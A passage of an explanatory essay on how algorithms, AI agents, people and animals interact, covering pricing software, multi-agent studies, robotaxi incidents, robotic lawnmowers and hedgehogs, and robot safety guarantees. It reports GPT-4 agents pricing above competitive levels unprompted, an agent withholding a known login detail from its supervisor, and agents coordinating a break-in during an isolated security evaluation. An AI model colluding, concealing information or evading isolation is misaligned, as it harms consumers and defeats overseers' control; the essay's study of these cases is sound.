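The 2020 working paper "Algorithmic Pricing and Competition: Empirical Evidence from the German Retail Gasoline Market" found that stations with local competitors raised their margins by an average of 9 percent after they appeared to adopt pricing software, while stations without competitors did not. In markets with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28 percent if both adopted it and did not rise if only one did. The increase took about a year to emerge. The version published in 2024 again found that margins in markets with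 two or three stations rose only when all of them adopted the software.

If the programs had only been better at predicting demand, they should also have helped stations with no competitors, so the result points to weaker competition. The delay fits the idea that the programs needed time to learn. But the evidence that they learned to raise prices is weaker than the evidence that prices rose, because the economists could not see how the software worked and could not rule out that its makers had designed it to avoid price wars. They also had to infer which stations used it.

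Programs built on language models may not need long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer asked GPT-4 to set prices in a market much like Calvano's. Within a few hundred periods, it was setting prices above the competitive level. The researchers had told it to seek long-run profit and had not mentioned collusion.

The researchers did not prompt the programs to collude, but the wording of the instructions still affected prices. Prices were lower when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. A company could easily write a seemingly harmless sentence like this without knowing that it changes how much customers pay.

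### Conventions among language-model agents

Language-model agents usually learn from one another without any change to the underlying model. Each agent responds to a growing record of messages and results, which includes what other agents have written. Their training data also contains a great deal about human behaviour, so it is hard to tell whether a pattern in what they do came from their interaction, their training or their instructions.

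In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested whether groups of 24 to 200 such agents could form a shared convention. In each round, two agents each chose a name from a list, typically of ten. They gained points if the names matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its own last few rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group.

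Whole groups of agents soon agreed on one of ten names. If every agent had kept choosing at random, a pair would have matched 10 percent of the time. Some groups also favoured particular names even when individual agents had shown no preference between them at the start. A small minority that stuck to a new name could sometimes switch the whole group to it, although the size of the minority needed varied a lot from model to model.

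The instructions explain part of this. They rewarded matching, so the researchers had in effect asked each pair to agree. But the researchers neither chose the winning name nor asked the whole group to agree, so those results can more reasonably be called emergent.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg dispute even that claim. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) shows that the models can recognise this type of game and recall how it usually ends, because their training data includes accounts of it. This is a serious objection to treating the agents as a model of how human conventions began. It matters less to someone running a group of agents, because the group still reaches an agreement its operator did not choose.

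### Teams that fail

Agents can also fail to cooperate even when people ask them to. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues studied several systems that divide a job, such as writing software, among agents with different roles. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor design or instructions, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking of the result.

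In one example, a supervising agent asked another agent to log in with an email address. The second agent found in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor and used the wrong details anyway, so the login failed.

Breakdowns between agents accounted for roughly a third of the failures. Many of the rest came from the instructions, including unclear roles and no clear rule for when to stop, so it would be misleading to call all the failures emergent. The researchers tried better instructions and a better arrangement of the agents in some systems, which helped, but many failures remained. Current models are much more capable than those in the study and probably make fewer individual mistakes, but one agent may still fail to pass on what another needs to know.

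### Agents in large numbers

Large public experiments are even harder to interpret. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and quickly attracted attention for posts in which agents appeared to found a religion and discuss their human owners. The security company Wiz then reported that the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, and that the site could not verify whether a post came from an agent or a person. Some of the behaviour may have emerged among the agents, but readers could not tell which behaviour from the posts alone.

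Lewis Hammond and a large group of colleagues offer a way to organise such cases in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). They describe three ways for groups of agents to go wrong:

- **Miscoordination.** Agents with the same goal fail to work together, like the team with the wrong username.
- **Conflict.** Agents with different goals make things worse for one another, as the pricebots did in their price wars.
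- **Collusion.** Agents cooperate when people do not want them to, as Calvano's programs did.

They also list seven factors that make these failures more likely, including unequal information, unstable feedback and "emergent agency", in which a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents coordinated in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in which they were supposed to work in isolation. The evaluation had supplied the task, but nobody had designed the agents to coordinate.

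Hammond and colleagues' categories describe what went wrong, but not who or what caused it. Two agents can collude because they learned to, because their instructions encouraged it or because their owners wanted it, and each cause needs a different remedy. An operator can often find the cause by changing the instructions and running the agents again, as researchers did with a single sentence of the instructions in the study of GPT-4's prices.

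Small trials may miss the problem. Xing and Lin (2025) warn in *Looking Forward*, a chapter on the reliability of AI agents, that some behaviours appear only at scale and can be hard to reverse once they begin. They recommend monitoring the whole system as well as each agent, but present this largely as a research problem.

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) tests one form of such monitoring against harmful emergent norms, which it defines as persistent violations that no single agent's policy contains. In simulations of up to 500 agents, some of them deliberately hostile, software traced harmful patterns and adjusted the rewards or policies of the agents responsible. The software reduced violations in 96 percent of the conditions tested, but the median reduction was only about 12 percent.

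## People who adapt to the machine

An operator can change the instructions of a software agent that causes trouble, but has no such control over a pedestrian. People also learn much faster than the pricing programs, which needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. For example, a pedestrian may step out in front of a robotaxi after seeing robotaxis stop for them only twice.

### Playing chicken at a crossing

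In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies the game to a pedestrian and a car at a crossing. Pedestrians now usually let cars go first, even when the pedestrians have the right of way, because a collision would harm them far more than the driver, who may be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car is never drunk and obeys the law, so a pedestrian can cross in front of it if it has enough room to brake.

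*Autonomous cars, pedestrians, and the game of chicken*, a post on an economics blog, puts invented numbers on the game.

In each cell of the 2019 post's table, a higher number is better.

| | Car goes | Car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | Pedestrian −5, car −3 | Pedestrian 3, car 1 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | Pedestrian 1, car 3 | Pedestrian 0, car 0 |

The game has two Nash equilibria. Either the car goes and the pedestrian waits, or the other way round. Road rules and habits decide which of the two happens. If everybody knows that the car will always wait, only the right-hand column matters. The pedestrian gets 3 by going and 0 by waiting, so the pedestrian always goes.

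The pedestrian's choice can change if there is some chance, *q*, that the car fails to stop. Going is worth 3(1 − *q*) − 5*q*, or 3 − 8*q*, and waiting is worth *q*, so the pedestrian should go if *q* is below one third. That threshold is far too high, because −5 is too mild a score for a serious injury. With −1,000 instead, the pedestrian should go only if *q* is below about 0.3 percent. A small chance of meeting a drunk driver is therefore enough to keep people on the kerb, and a car that reliably stops removes that risk.

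One such crossing does no harm overall, because the two payoffs add up to 4 in both equilibria and the pedestrian gains exactly what the car's passenger loses. It becomes a problem when hundreds of people do it on the same street. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball compares the passenger's experience to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". He thought cities might respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or might give more streets to pedestrians. Whether the pedestrians are exploiting the machine depends partly on whose time matters more.

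### What people do around real self-driving cars

*Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian survey of 493 people, who said they would be more willing to cross in risky situations in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one. Survey answers are weak evidence of how people behave when crossing a road.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested 27 people with a real vehicle, in 20 crossings each. The software always left some chance that the vehicle would not give way, so that pedestrians could not rely on it to do so. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres a second, about a seventh of normal walking speed, and the participants had to take tiny steps.

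Pedestrians won 57 percent of the contests, but this figure means little by itself because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close. More interestingly, pedestrians behaved as if a collision were only as bad as losing about three seconds. People would normally treat a collision as much worse, but this vehicle was very slow and carried an operator who could stop it. The operator made three emergency stops, and the participants involved said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose, so they had adapted to the safety measure as well as to the car.

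The best evidence from real traffic shows drivers leaving smaller gaps when they cut in ahead of Waymo's self-driving cars than ahead of human drivers. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used Waymo's recordings to compare 706 cut-ins ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 ahead of a human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres for Waymo's cars and 9.57 metres for human drivers. The difference remained when comparing cars travelling at similar speeds.

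They offer two explanations. Drivers may be taking advantage of a car that will let them in, or they may have correctly learned that it brakes smoothly, so a shorter gap is safe. The data fit the second explanation at least as well. Gaps under 5 metres were less common in front of Waymo's cars (9.1 percent against 14.4 percent). In 91 percent of the Waymo cases, the driver cutting in was going at least as fast as the Waymo car, so the gap wasn't closing at that moment.

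Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that self-driving cars plan for an extra buffer of at least 2 metres. That may be sensible, but drivers can cut into a longer gap more easily, and they could adapt to the buffer too.

### Bainbridge's ironies

People who work with a machine adapt in another way, by losing the skills it has taken over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in chemical plants and other process industries, where operators were expected to take over from automatic controls in an emergency. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argues as follows:

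1. Designers consider the operator unreliable, so they automate everything they can. The operator keeps whatever they could not work out how to automate, mainly watching the process and taking over when it goes wrong.
2. Manual skill fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, but one who has only been watching may overshoot in both directions.
3. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. The first operators of an automated plant still have skills from running it by hand, but their successors never acquire them.
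4. Taking over requires an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one, while an emergency may leave no time at all.
5. Watching harder won't help. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can watch instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

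An emergency therefore demands more skill than usual from an operator who has had less practice. If engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator also has no good way to judge which of its decisions to accept, and Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task".

She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or train on simulators, although nobody can simulate an unknown fault. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

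In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of the same loss of skill at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced software to help doctors spot growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before its introduction and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards.

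That is a large drop in a few months, but the study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of it. The study also measured skill in ordinary examinations, whereas Bainbridge was mostly worried about emergencies, which people get even less practice at handling.

### Misread signals

People and machines also have to predict each other's next actions. Harel and colleagues describe a delivery vehicle handing a delicate package to a worker. The vehicle has to detect whether the worker has a firm hold before it lets go, and the worker has to know that it won't let go until then.

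Predicting whether a pedestrian will cross is just as hard. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars in one week that failed to stop when he was crossing a street. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?* quotes him as saying that putting one foot in the road stopped the cars only sometimes, but darting out did stop them.

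A self-driving car's prediction about a pedestrian can make itself come true. Suppose the software estimates a 40 percent chance that a woman at the kerb will cross, and the car slows only if the estimate is above 50 percent. The car keeps rolling, so she steps back. The estimate falls to 20 percent and the car speeds up, so she steps back again. She wanted to cross all along, but each reaction made her less likely to do so. She may also learn to dart out instead of waiting politely, which is dangerous if the next car has a human driver.

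A similar loop can develop over months, because companies adapt too. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes cars that bend traffic laws and wait less patiently for pedestrians. One passenger used to avoid taking them downtown, after getting stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car, but now thinks they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver. If people push in front of cautious cars, a company has good reason to make the cars more assertive, and anyone still relying on the old caution may then get hurt. Millard-Ball's game assumes everybody knows the car will stop, but Fowler's videos already show that cars on the street don't always do so.

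### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk against the signal and starts to cross the robotaxi's lane. |
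| −5.3 | She leaves that lane. The robotaxi has meanwhile accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 | A human driver in a Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet in front of it. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops with her underneath. |
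| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good. |

The robotaxi could have avoided hitting her by braking at −0.78 seconds. Earlier, its software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it was not built to account for collisions between two other parties.

Cruise says the software then classified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. An error in its map contributed to the decision to pull over, even though the car was already in the outermost lane. The car stopped early only because the woman's legs made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

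Cruise had foreseen that its cars would crash and might need to move out of the way afterwards, but it had not prepared them for a person trapped underneath. Staff described tracking a pedestrian through such an event as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The first impact resulted from how the woman, the Nissan's driver and the robotaxi interacted, although the robotaxi braked late. The dragging was mainly a design fault. No component had broken, but the investigators acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on.

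Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. They had no time to form the understanding of the situation that Bainbridge's operators needed. Koopman argues that the car should have required their permission before moving again. That would have been a better use of people than asking them to catch a mistake already under way.

### Waymo and the school buses

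American drivers going in either direction generally have to stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign and flashes its red lights. In September 2025 somebody in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off. Federal regulators opened an investigation in October. Waymo said the bus had partly blocked a driveway the car was leaving, and the lights and sign were not visible from there.

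The Austin school district then reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of these incidents happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles in December, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026. Nobody had reported an injury in these incidents.

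Waymo certainly foresaw school buses, and the rule that traffic must stop for them is decades old. It may not have foreseen the view from the driveway in Atlanta, but 19 cases in one district point to a plain software fault that the whole fleet shared. The fault is more dangerous because children learn that traffic stops for the bus, so they may walk into the road without looking.

A quick reaction only partly substitutes for stopping in advance. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to less than 6, and the child had minor injuries.

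### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions on the day of the outage. But a car sometimes sends a request to a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a reply. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small.

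Suppose ten agents each need a minute to answer a request. If 30 cars send requests at the same moment, the last one waits three minutes, which other drivers would hardly notice on such an evening. With 300 cars, the longest wait grows to half an hour.

Waymo had planned for a traffic light losing power, but it had not prepared adequately for many lights going dark across a city. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of an interaction. The cars, the agents and the confirmation rule all worked as Waymo intended, but together they produced a traffic jam because so many cars needed help at once. Like a precaution in the AWS outage, the confirmation rule contributed to the problem.

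### Repairs that hide faults

People solve problems for these machines as well as cause them. Drivers make room for a car that merges badly, and remote agents answer questions that the software cannot. Bainbridge pointed out that written procedures never cover everything, so operators have to handle what the procedures leave out. Machines also compensate for human errors. After a driver cut in, Waymo's cars typically slowed by 2.4 km/h, compared with 1.4 km/h for human drivers.

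These repairs prevent accidents but also hide the faults that made them necessary. Bainbridge saw that automatic controls in process plants could similarly "camouflage" a developing failure by compensating for it until it was beyond control.

Suppose a robotaxi merges badly once in 10,000 trips, and other drivers prevent a crash 99 times out of 100. A hundred cars making 20 trips a day each would have a bad merge every five days but a crash only once in 500 days. The company might reasonably think its cars had no problem with merging. With 10,000 cars running the same software, there would be 20 bad merges a day and a crash every five days.

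The crash rate per trip can also rise as machines replace the people who were making room for them. If a tenth of the surrounding vehicles were machines that never made room, about 11 percent of bad merges would end in a crash instead of 1 percent. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since Waymo's cars do slow down for others. Still, a company can't assume that its cars will compensate for one another's mistakes as well as people do.

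Human drivers also benefit from other people's patience, so it doesn't invalidate the IIHS comparison, which found 68 percent fewer crashes for Waymo. But because other people prevent some crashes, crash counts are a poor way to find faults early. A company can learn more by also counting how often its cars need help, such as when they send a request to a remote agent or another driver has to brake hard. In San Francisco, multiplying the confirmation requests per car on an ordinary day by the size of the fleet would have given Waymo some warning.

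## Animals as parties the designer did not consult

Animals can't report a problem with a machine, so designers may learn of it only when somebody finds an injured animal. Other problems are easier to notice, because a company can count how often its cars request help, and a pedestrian who has a bad experience can film it or complain.

Animals do not follow traffic rules, and nobody can warn them. Many are small, or move in ways that the machine's detectors were never trained to recognise. Animals also get used to machines, so a cat that has walked under parked cars for years without harm has no reason to expect the next one to move.

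### The cat on 16th Street

KitKat, a tabby, had lived for six years at Randa's Market, a shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Mission Local (2025), a neighbourhood news site, published a comment from a reader who used to worry because the cat walked around under cars outside the shop. Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a Waymo car ran over KitKat outside the shop.

Three days later, Waymo said that "a nearby cat darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away", but two people who had just left a nearby bar said the cat had sat in front of the car for about seven seconds and then walked under it.

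Security footage released in December supports the witnesses. According to a later report by Mission Local (2025), the cat was under the car for about 25 seconds. The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) adds an interview with Meg Brigman, a woman who appears in the video. Together, the accounts give this sequence:

1. The car waits for its passengers with its lights flashing. The cat goes under the front of it.
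2. Brigman crouches near the front right wheel and tries to lure him out, but he retreats towards the back.
3. She moves away a couple of feet, and within seconds the car pulls out.
4. A rear tyre runs over the cat as he heads for the pavement. He died soon afterwards at an emergency vet's.

Waymo's first statement was therefore misleading about the timing, and it left out Brigman. Katherine Barna, a Waymo spokeswoman, said the company had watched the car's footage shortly after the death but did not mention Brigman because it did not want to suggest that she was to blame. That may have been kind, but an engineer would be most interested in the fact that the car drove off even though somebody had been trying to help.

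### What the car could have known

In 2019, Harel and colleagues asked about a pet under a parked car, and KitKat's death was a real case of this. Barna confirmed that Waymo's cars have no sensors underneath and pointed out that human drivers can't see under their cars either.

But the car had two other possible clues. One was the cat, which had been sitting in front of it. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that self-driving cars have no memory and lack "object permanence", so they immediately forget anything that disappears underneath them. The claim that they have no memory is probably too sweeping, since software that predicts where objects will go has to track them at least briefly. Waymo did not say in its statements to the two news outlets whether the car ever detected the cat.

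The other clue was Brigman, who had crouched to look under the car. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who specialises in vehicle technology, told The New York Times that Waymo's cars are good at predicting how a passer-by will move and can interpret a police officer's hand signals. He thought this car probably could not work out that Brigman's behaviour might mean trouble. Barna said the car pulled away once she was out of its path. A human driver could easily have missed the cat, but would have had a good chance of noticing Brigman and asking her what was wrong.

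Brigman had no good way to stop the car. A passenger can press a button to reach a human, but someone on the street can only scan a QR code, which opens a web page with contact details. She wondered whether to hit one of the cameras or scream, then froze. Her partner thought standing in front of the car would have been far too risky. The factory worker with the dropped contact lens had the same problem.

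Brigman and the shop's owner, Mike Zeidan, have both suggested putting sensors under the cars. A sensor might well have saved KitKat, although the car would also have needed a rule for what to do when it detected an animal. Even a crude rule, such as waiting a minute and then calling someone, would have been better than driving off.

### Too few cases to compare with human drivers

Robotaxis had hit other animals before KitKat. Guzman (2023) reports in *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’* that a Waymo car killed a dog in San Francisco in May 2023. A Cruise robotaxi injured a Labrador six weeks later, and another Waymo car killed a small dog about a month after KitKat's death.

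*The Death of KitKat*, a Changing Lanes commentary, counts the first three of these cases and says they are too few to be statistically significant. If such collisions happen independently, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from 0.6 to nearly nine for a period of that length.

Human drivers kill hundreds of animals a year in San Francisco, but they also drive many more miles than robotaxis do. The robotaxi count includes only known collisions, and the human count probably does too. Waymo's much better record with people does not show that its cars are safer for animals, because a car that detects adults very well can still detect cats poorly.

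### Eighteen lawnmowers and seventy hedgehogs

The evidence about robotic lawnmowers is better because researchers can repeat a garden collision many times. Hedgehogs feed on lawns at night, when some owners run their mowers. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021) tested 18 models on hedgehogs that had died at Danish rescue centres. Each model drove at four hedgehogs of different sizes, each in three positions, for a total of 216 tests.

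None of the mowers, even those with ultrasonic sensors or a camera, detected a hedgehog without touching it. Many bumped into the animal and turned away without harming it, but others drove over it. In 36 tests the mower passed over a young hedgehog without visible damage, because the animal was too small for the blades to reach. The blades injured the hedgehog in 45 of the other 180 tests, with injuries ranging from small punctures to a partial decapitation.

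| Design | Tests with blade injuries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed blades | 27 of 50 | 54% |
| Pivoting blades, which fold away on hitting something hard | 18 of 130 | 14% |
| Rear-wheel drive | 44 of 151 | 29% |
| Front-wheel drive | 1 of 29 | 3% |
| No skid plate | 44 of 142 | 31% |
| Skid plate, which shields the blades | 1 of 38 | 3% |

These differences are weaker evidence about blades and wheels than they appear, because repeated tests of one mower are not independent. Every front-wheel-drive model also had pivoting blades, so it is hard to tell which feature helped. One Honda model with pivoting blades still caused injuries in eight of its nine counted tests, while a Gardena model caused none in ten.

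A second round of tests supports this caution. Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, tested 19 models, including several from the first round. They allowed for differences between models in their analysis and found no clear effect of any design feature. But only two of the 19 had fixed blades, so this is weak evidence that blade type doesn't matter.

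The size of the hedgehog mattered more. The risk of injury was highest for animals about 7 centimetres tall and fell for taller ones. The newer mowers generally did less harm. One mower turned away before touching the hedgehog but drove over it when the researchers repeated the test. They suspect that the mower had detected their camera the first time.

Most of the 2023 tests took place at the headquarters of Husqvarna, which makes many of the mowers and supplied some of them. This possible conflict of interest is less of a concern because the researchers published the results for every model, including Husqvarna's.

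### Most live hedgehogs did not run away

Tests on dead hedgehogs can't show whether a live one would move out of a mower's way, so the researchers also tested live ones. In *Facing Danger* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023), a mower without blades drove towards 50 hedgehogs that were about to leave a rescue centre. It stopped a metre away from the first ten and half a metre away from the rest. Each hedgehog encountered the mower twice.

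A hedgehog can run at up to 50 metres a minute and this mower moved at about 23, so the animals could easily have outrun it. They ran in only 15 of the 100 tests. In 43, they stayed upright with the head tucked in, though the researchers had placed them in that position at the start, so this figure may partly reflect the set-up. Only one hedgehog curled up completely. Freezing and curling up may be good defences against a predator, but they offer little protection from a machine that has to bump into an animal to detect it.

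The hedgehogs were more cautious the second time they met a mower. The researchers suggest that hedgehogs may learn to avoid mowers after one harmless meeting. But the second test followed immediately after the first, so stress could also explain their caution, and two meetings show little about how their behaviour changes over a summer. A hedgehog that meets a harmless mower every night might instead lose its fear, which would put it at risk if the neighbours bought a more dangerous model, but the study did not test this.

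### A crash test for mowers

The 2023 mower study also proposed a standard safety test. A mower would drive at dummy hedgehogs of two sizes, 60 times for each size, with 20 trials in each of three positions. It would earn a "safe" label only if it never did more than nudge or flip a dummy. Driving over a dummy, even without injuring it, would rule out the label, and a mower whose blades injured a dummy even once would fail.

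This is a demanding test for a garden machine, but it can't rule out rare injuries. A mower that injures one in every 100 hedgehogs it meets would have about a 30 percent chance of completing all 120 trials without an injury (0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30). If no injuries occurred, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the injury rate at about 2.5 percent, provided that real hedgehogs are like the dummies.

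The researchers wanted CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical products, to adopt the test. At the time, the dummies were still in development and the procedure needed validation.

Owners of robotic mowers are advised to run them only in daylight and to check the lawn first. This limits the conditions in which the mower operates, so it works even if the mower can't detect hedgehogs. It isn't perfect, because fledglings and some hedgehogs are active by day.

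The tests measure what happens in a collision, but Rasmussen and colleagues could not say how often hedgehogs meet mowers, and nobody had rigorously counted the injuries. Mowers may therefore be a serious cause of the hedgehog's decline in Europe or a minor one.

### Kangaroos in mid-air

In Sweden, Volvo had studied moose, reindeer and cows, which are large and fairly slow. The World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017) reports that Volvo still had no reliable way to detect kangaroos after 18 months of research at a nature reserve in Canberra, Australia.

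ITS International explains that the system judged an animal's distance using the ground as a reference. A kangaroo therefore looked further away in mid-hop and closer when it landed.

Some simple geometry shows how large the error could be. Suppose a camera is at height *h*, and the animal's feet are at height *z* and distance *d*. If the software assumes that the feet are on the ground, it extends the line of sight until it meets the road, and calculates

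apparent distance = *d* × *h* ÷ (*h* − *z*)

If the camera is mounted 1.5 metres above the ground and the kangaroo is 20 metres away, a half-metre hop makes the animal appear to be 30 metres away. When it lands, it seems to jump 10 metres towards the car. A walking moose keeps some of its feet on the ground, so tests on moose would not have revealed this error.

This was a fault in one system in 2017, and Just Auto reported at the time that Volvo expected to fix it. A sensor that measures distance directly would not make the same mistake. The case still shows how easily designers can make an assumption without noticing, because it holds for all the animals they have studied.

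Cars can also reduce the danger without recognising the animal. A Volvo engineer told Smithsonian Magazine that driving more slowly is the first step towards hitting fewer moose. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 55 metres to stop from 100 km/h, but only about 35 metres from 80 km/h.

### Ravens that attacked delivery drones

Hedgehogs and kangaroos mostly get in a machine's way, but some animals attack it. In 2021, ravens in the Canberra suburb of Harrison swooped at Wing's delivery drones and pecked them in mid-air. Wing paused deliveries to some customers and asked the ornithologist Neil Hermes to investigate.

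Australian Aviation reports that a pair of ravens was protecting three chicks in a nearby tree. The birds approached from behind and tried to grab the drone's tail, as they would an eagle's. Flying over the nest was enough to provoke them, even when a drone was operating correctly.

Wing resumed deliveries after the chicks had left the nest. The pause worked because the nest stayed in one place and the danger lasted only a season. Wing told the Illawarra Mercury that direct contact with birds was extremely rare in tens of thousands of Australian deliveries that year. This is the company's own account, and it does not cover birds that a drone disturbed without touching.

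### How much to risk for an animal

People disagree about how far a machine should endanger people or property to spare an animal. The best argument for putting people first is based on the size of a fleet. Suppose 10,000 cars each brake hard for an animal ten times a year, and one such stop in 10,000 injures a person, perhaps in a car behind. The company's braking rule would then cause ten injuries a year. A driver who brakes for a dog doesn't have to consider that total, but whoever writes the rule does. The injured people also never agreed to take the risk.

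The best argument on the animals' side is that they can suffer, and they bear the risk without benefiting from the ride. A driver with half a second to react deserves some leniency, but a designer has months to choose lower speeds, better sensors or a seasonal pause. Most of these take extra time or money and don't endanger anyone. Waymo's defenders fairly answer the claim that robotaxis are unusually dangerous by pointing out that human drivers kill animals too, but that doesn't excuse a company from taking cheap precautions.

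The first argument is strongest on a fast road, where sparing a rabbit could mean swerving into traffic, and the second at the kerb, where sparing KitKat would have delayed the passengers only briefly. It is reasonable to accept both arguments and require machines to spare animals even when this causes delay or moderate expense, but not when it seriously endangers people.

The remaining question is how much expense is moderate. If a sensor under the car cost $200, fitting it to Waymo's 1,000 cars in the Bay Area would cost $200,000. If the sensors saved two animals a year across the fleet for five years, that would be $20,000 per animal, which many people would consider too much. But such a sensor might also have detected the woman trapped under the Cruise robotaxi in 2023, so saving animals isn't the only benefit to weigh against the cost. Hitting a guide dog also endangers the person who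 relies on it.

If a rule always favours animals, a teenager with a stuffed toy can block a street. But a rule that gives animals little weight depends on the machine identifying them correctly, and software that mistakes a crawling baby for an animal would take too little care around the baby. Even somebody who doesn't care about animals therefore has a good reason to want the machine to stop for any small living thing at low speeds, when stopping causes little trouble.

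## What a guarantee about behaviour can promise

Designers can limit what a robot does in an encounter even though they cannot predict the encounter. For example, a robot that stops for any small living thing does not have to tell whether it has met a cat or a baby, or predict what either will do next.

In noughts and crosses, a careful player cannot predict where the opponent will go next, but can always get at least a draw because there is a good answer to every move. Bounding a result means showing that it stays within some limit whichever move comes, and this is often possible without predicting the move.

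In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) take this approach to moving obstacles such as people. They assume only that an obstacle never exceeds a known speed; it may change direction at any moment.

Suppose a parking robot travels at 1 metre per second, takes up to 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It covers up to 0.1 metres before braking and 0.25 metres during the half second it takes to stop. A person running at 3 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in those 0.6 seconds. If the person is more than 2.15 metres away when the robot decides to keep going, the robot will have stopped before they can touch, whichever way the person runs.

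The speed limit is a prediction about people, but a much weaker one than a forecast of where they will go. If the limit were more cautious and allowed for a sprinter at 10 metres per second, the robot would need 6.35 metres and would hardly ever move in a busy garage.

### The four parts of a guarantee

It is easier to judge a guarantee after splitting it into four parts.

| Part | Question | The parking robot |
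|---|---|---|
| Property | What will or won't happen? | The robot is never moving when it and a person touch. |
| Assumptions | What has to be true? | Nobody moves faster than 3 m/s. The brakes deliver at least 2 m/s². The robot reacts within 0.1 seconds. Its sensors locate everyone nearby. |
| Range of conditions | Where and when does it apply? | In this garage, on a dry floor, at up to 1 m/s, with any number of people. |
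| Evidence | Why believe it? | A computer-checked proof about a model of the robot, and tests of whether the real robot matches the model. |

A claim that a robot is "99.9 percent safe" contains none of the parts of a guarantee, though there may be unstated evidence behind it. The parts also depend on one another. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking force, it needs 3.9 metres to stop instead of 2.15. A robot that still uses the shorter distance has no guarantee, even though the proof is correct.

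### Why nobody can promise "no collision ever"

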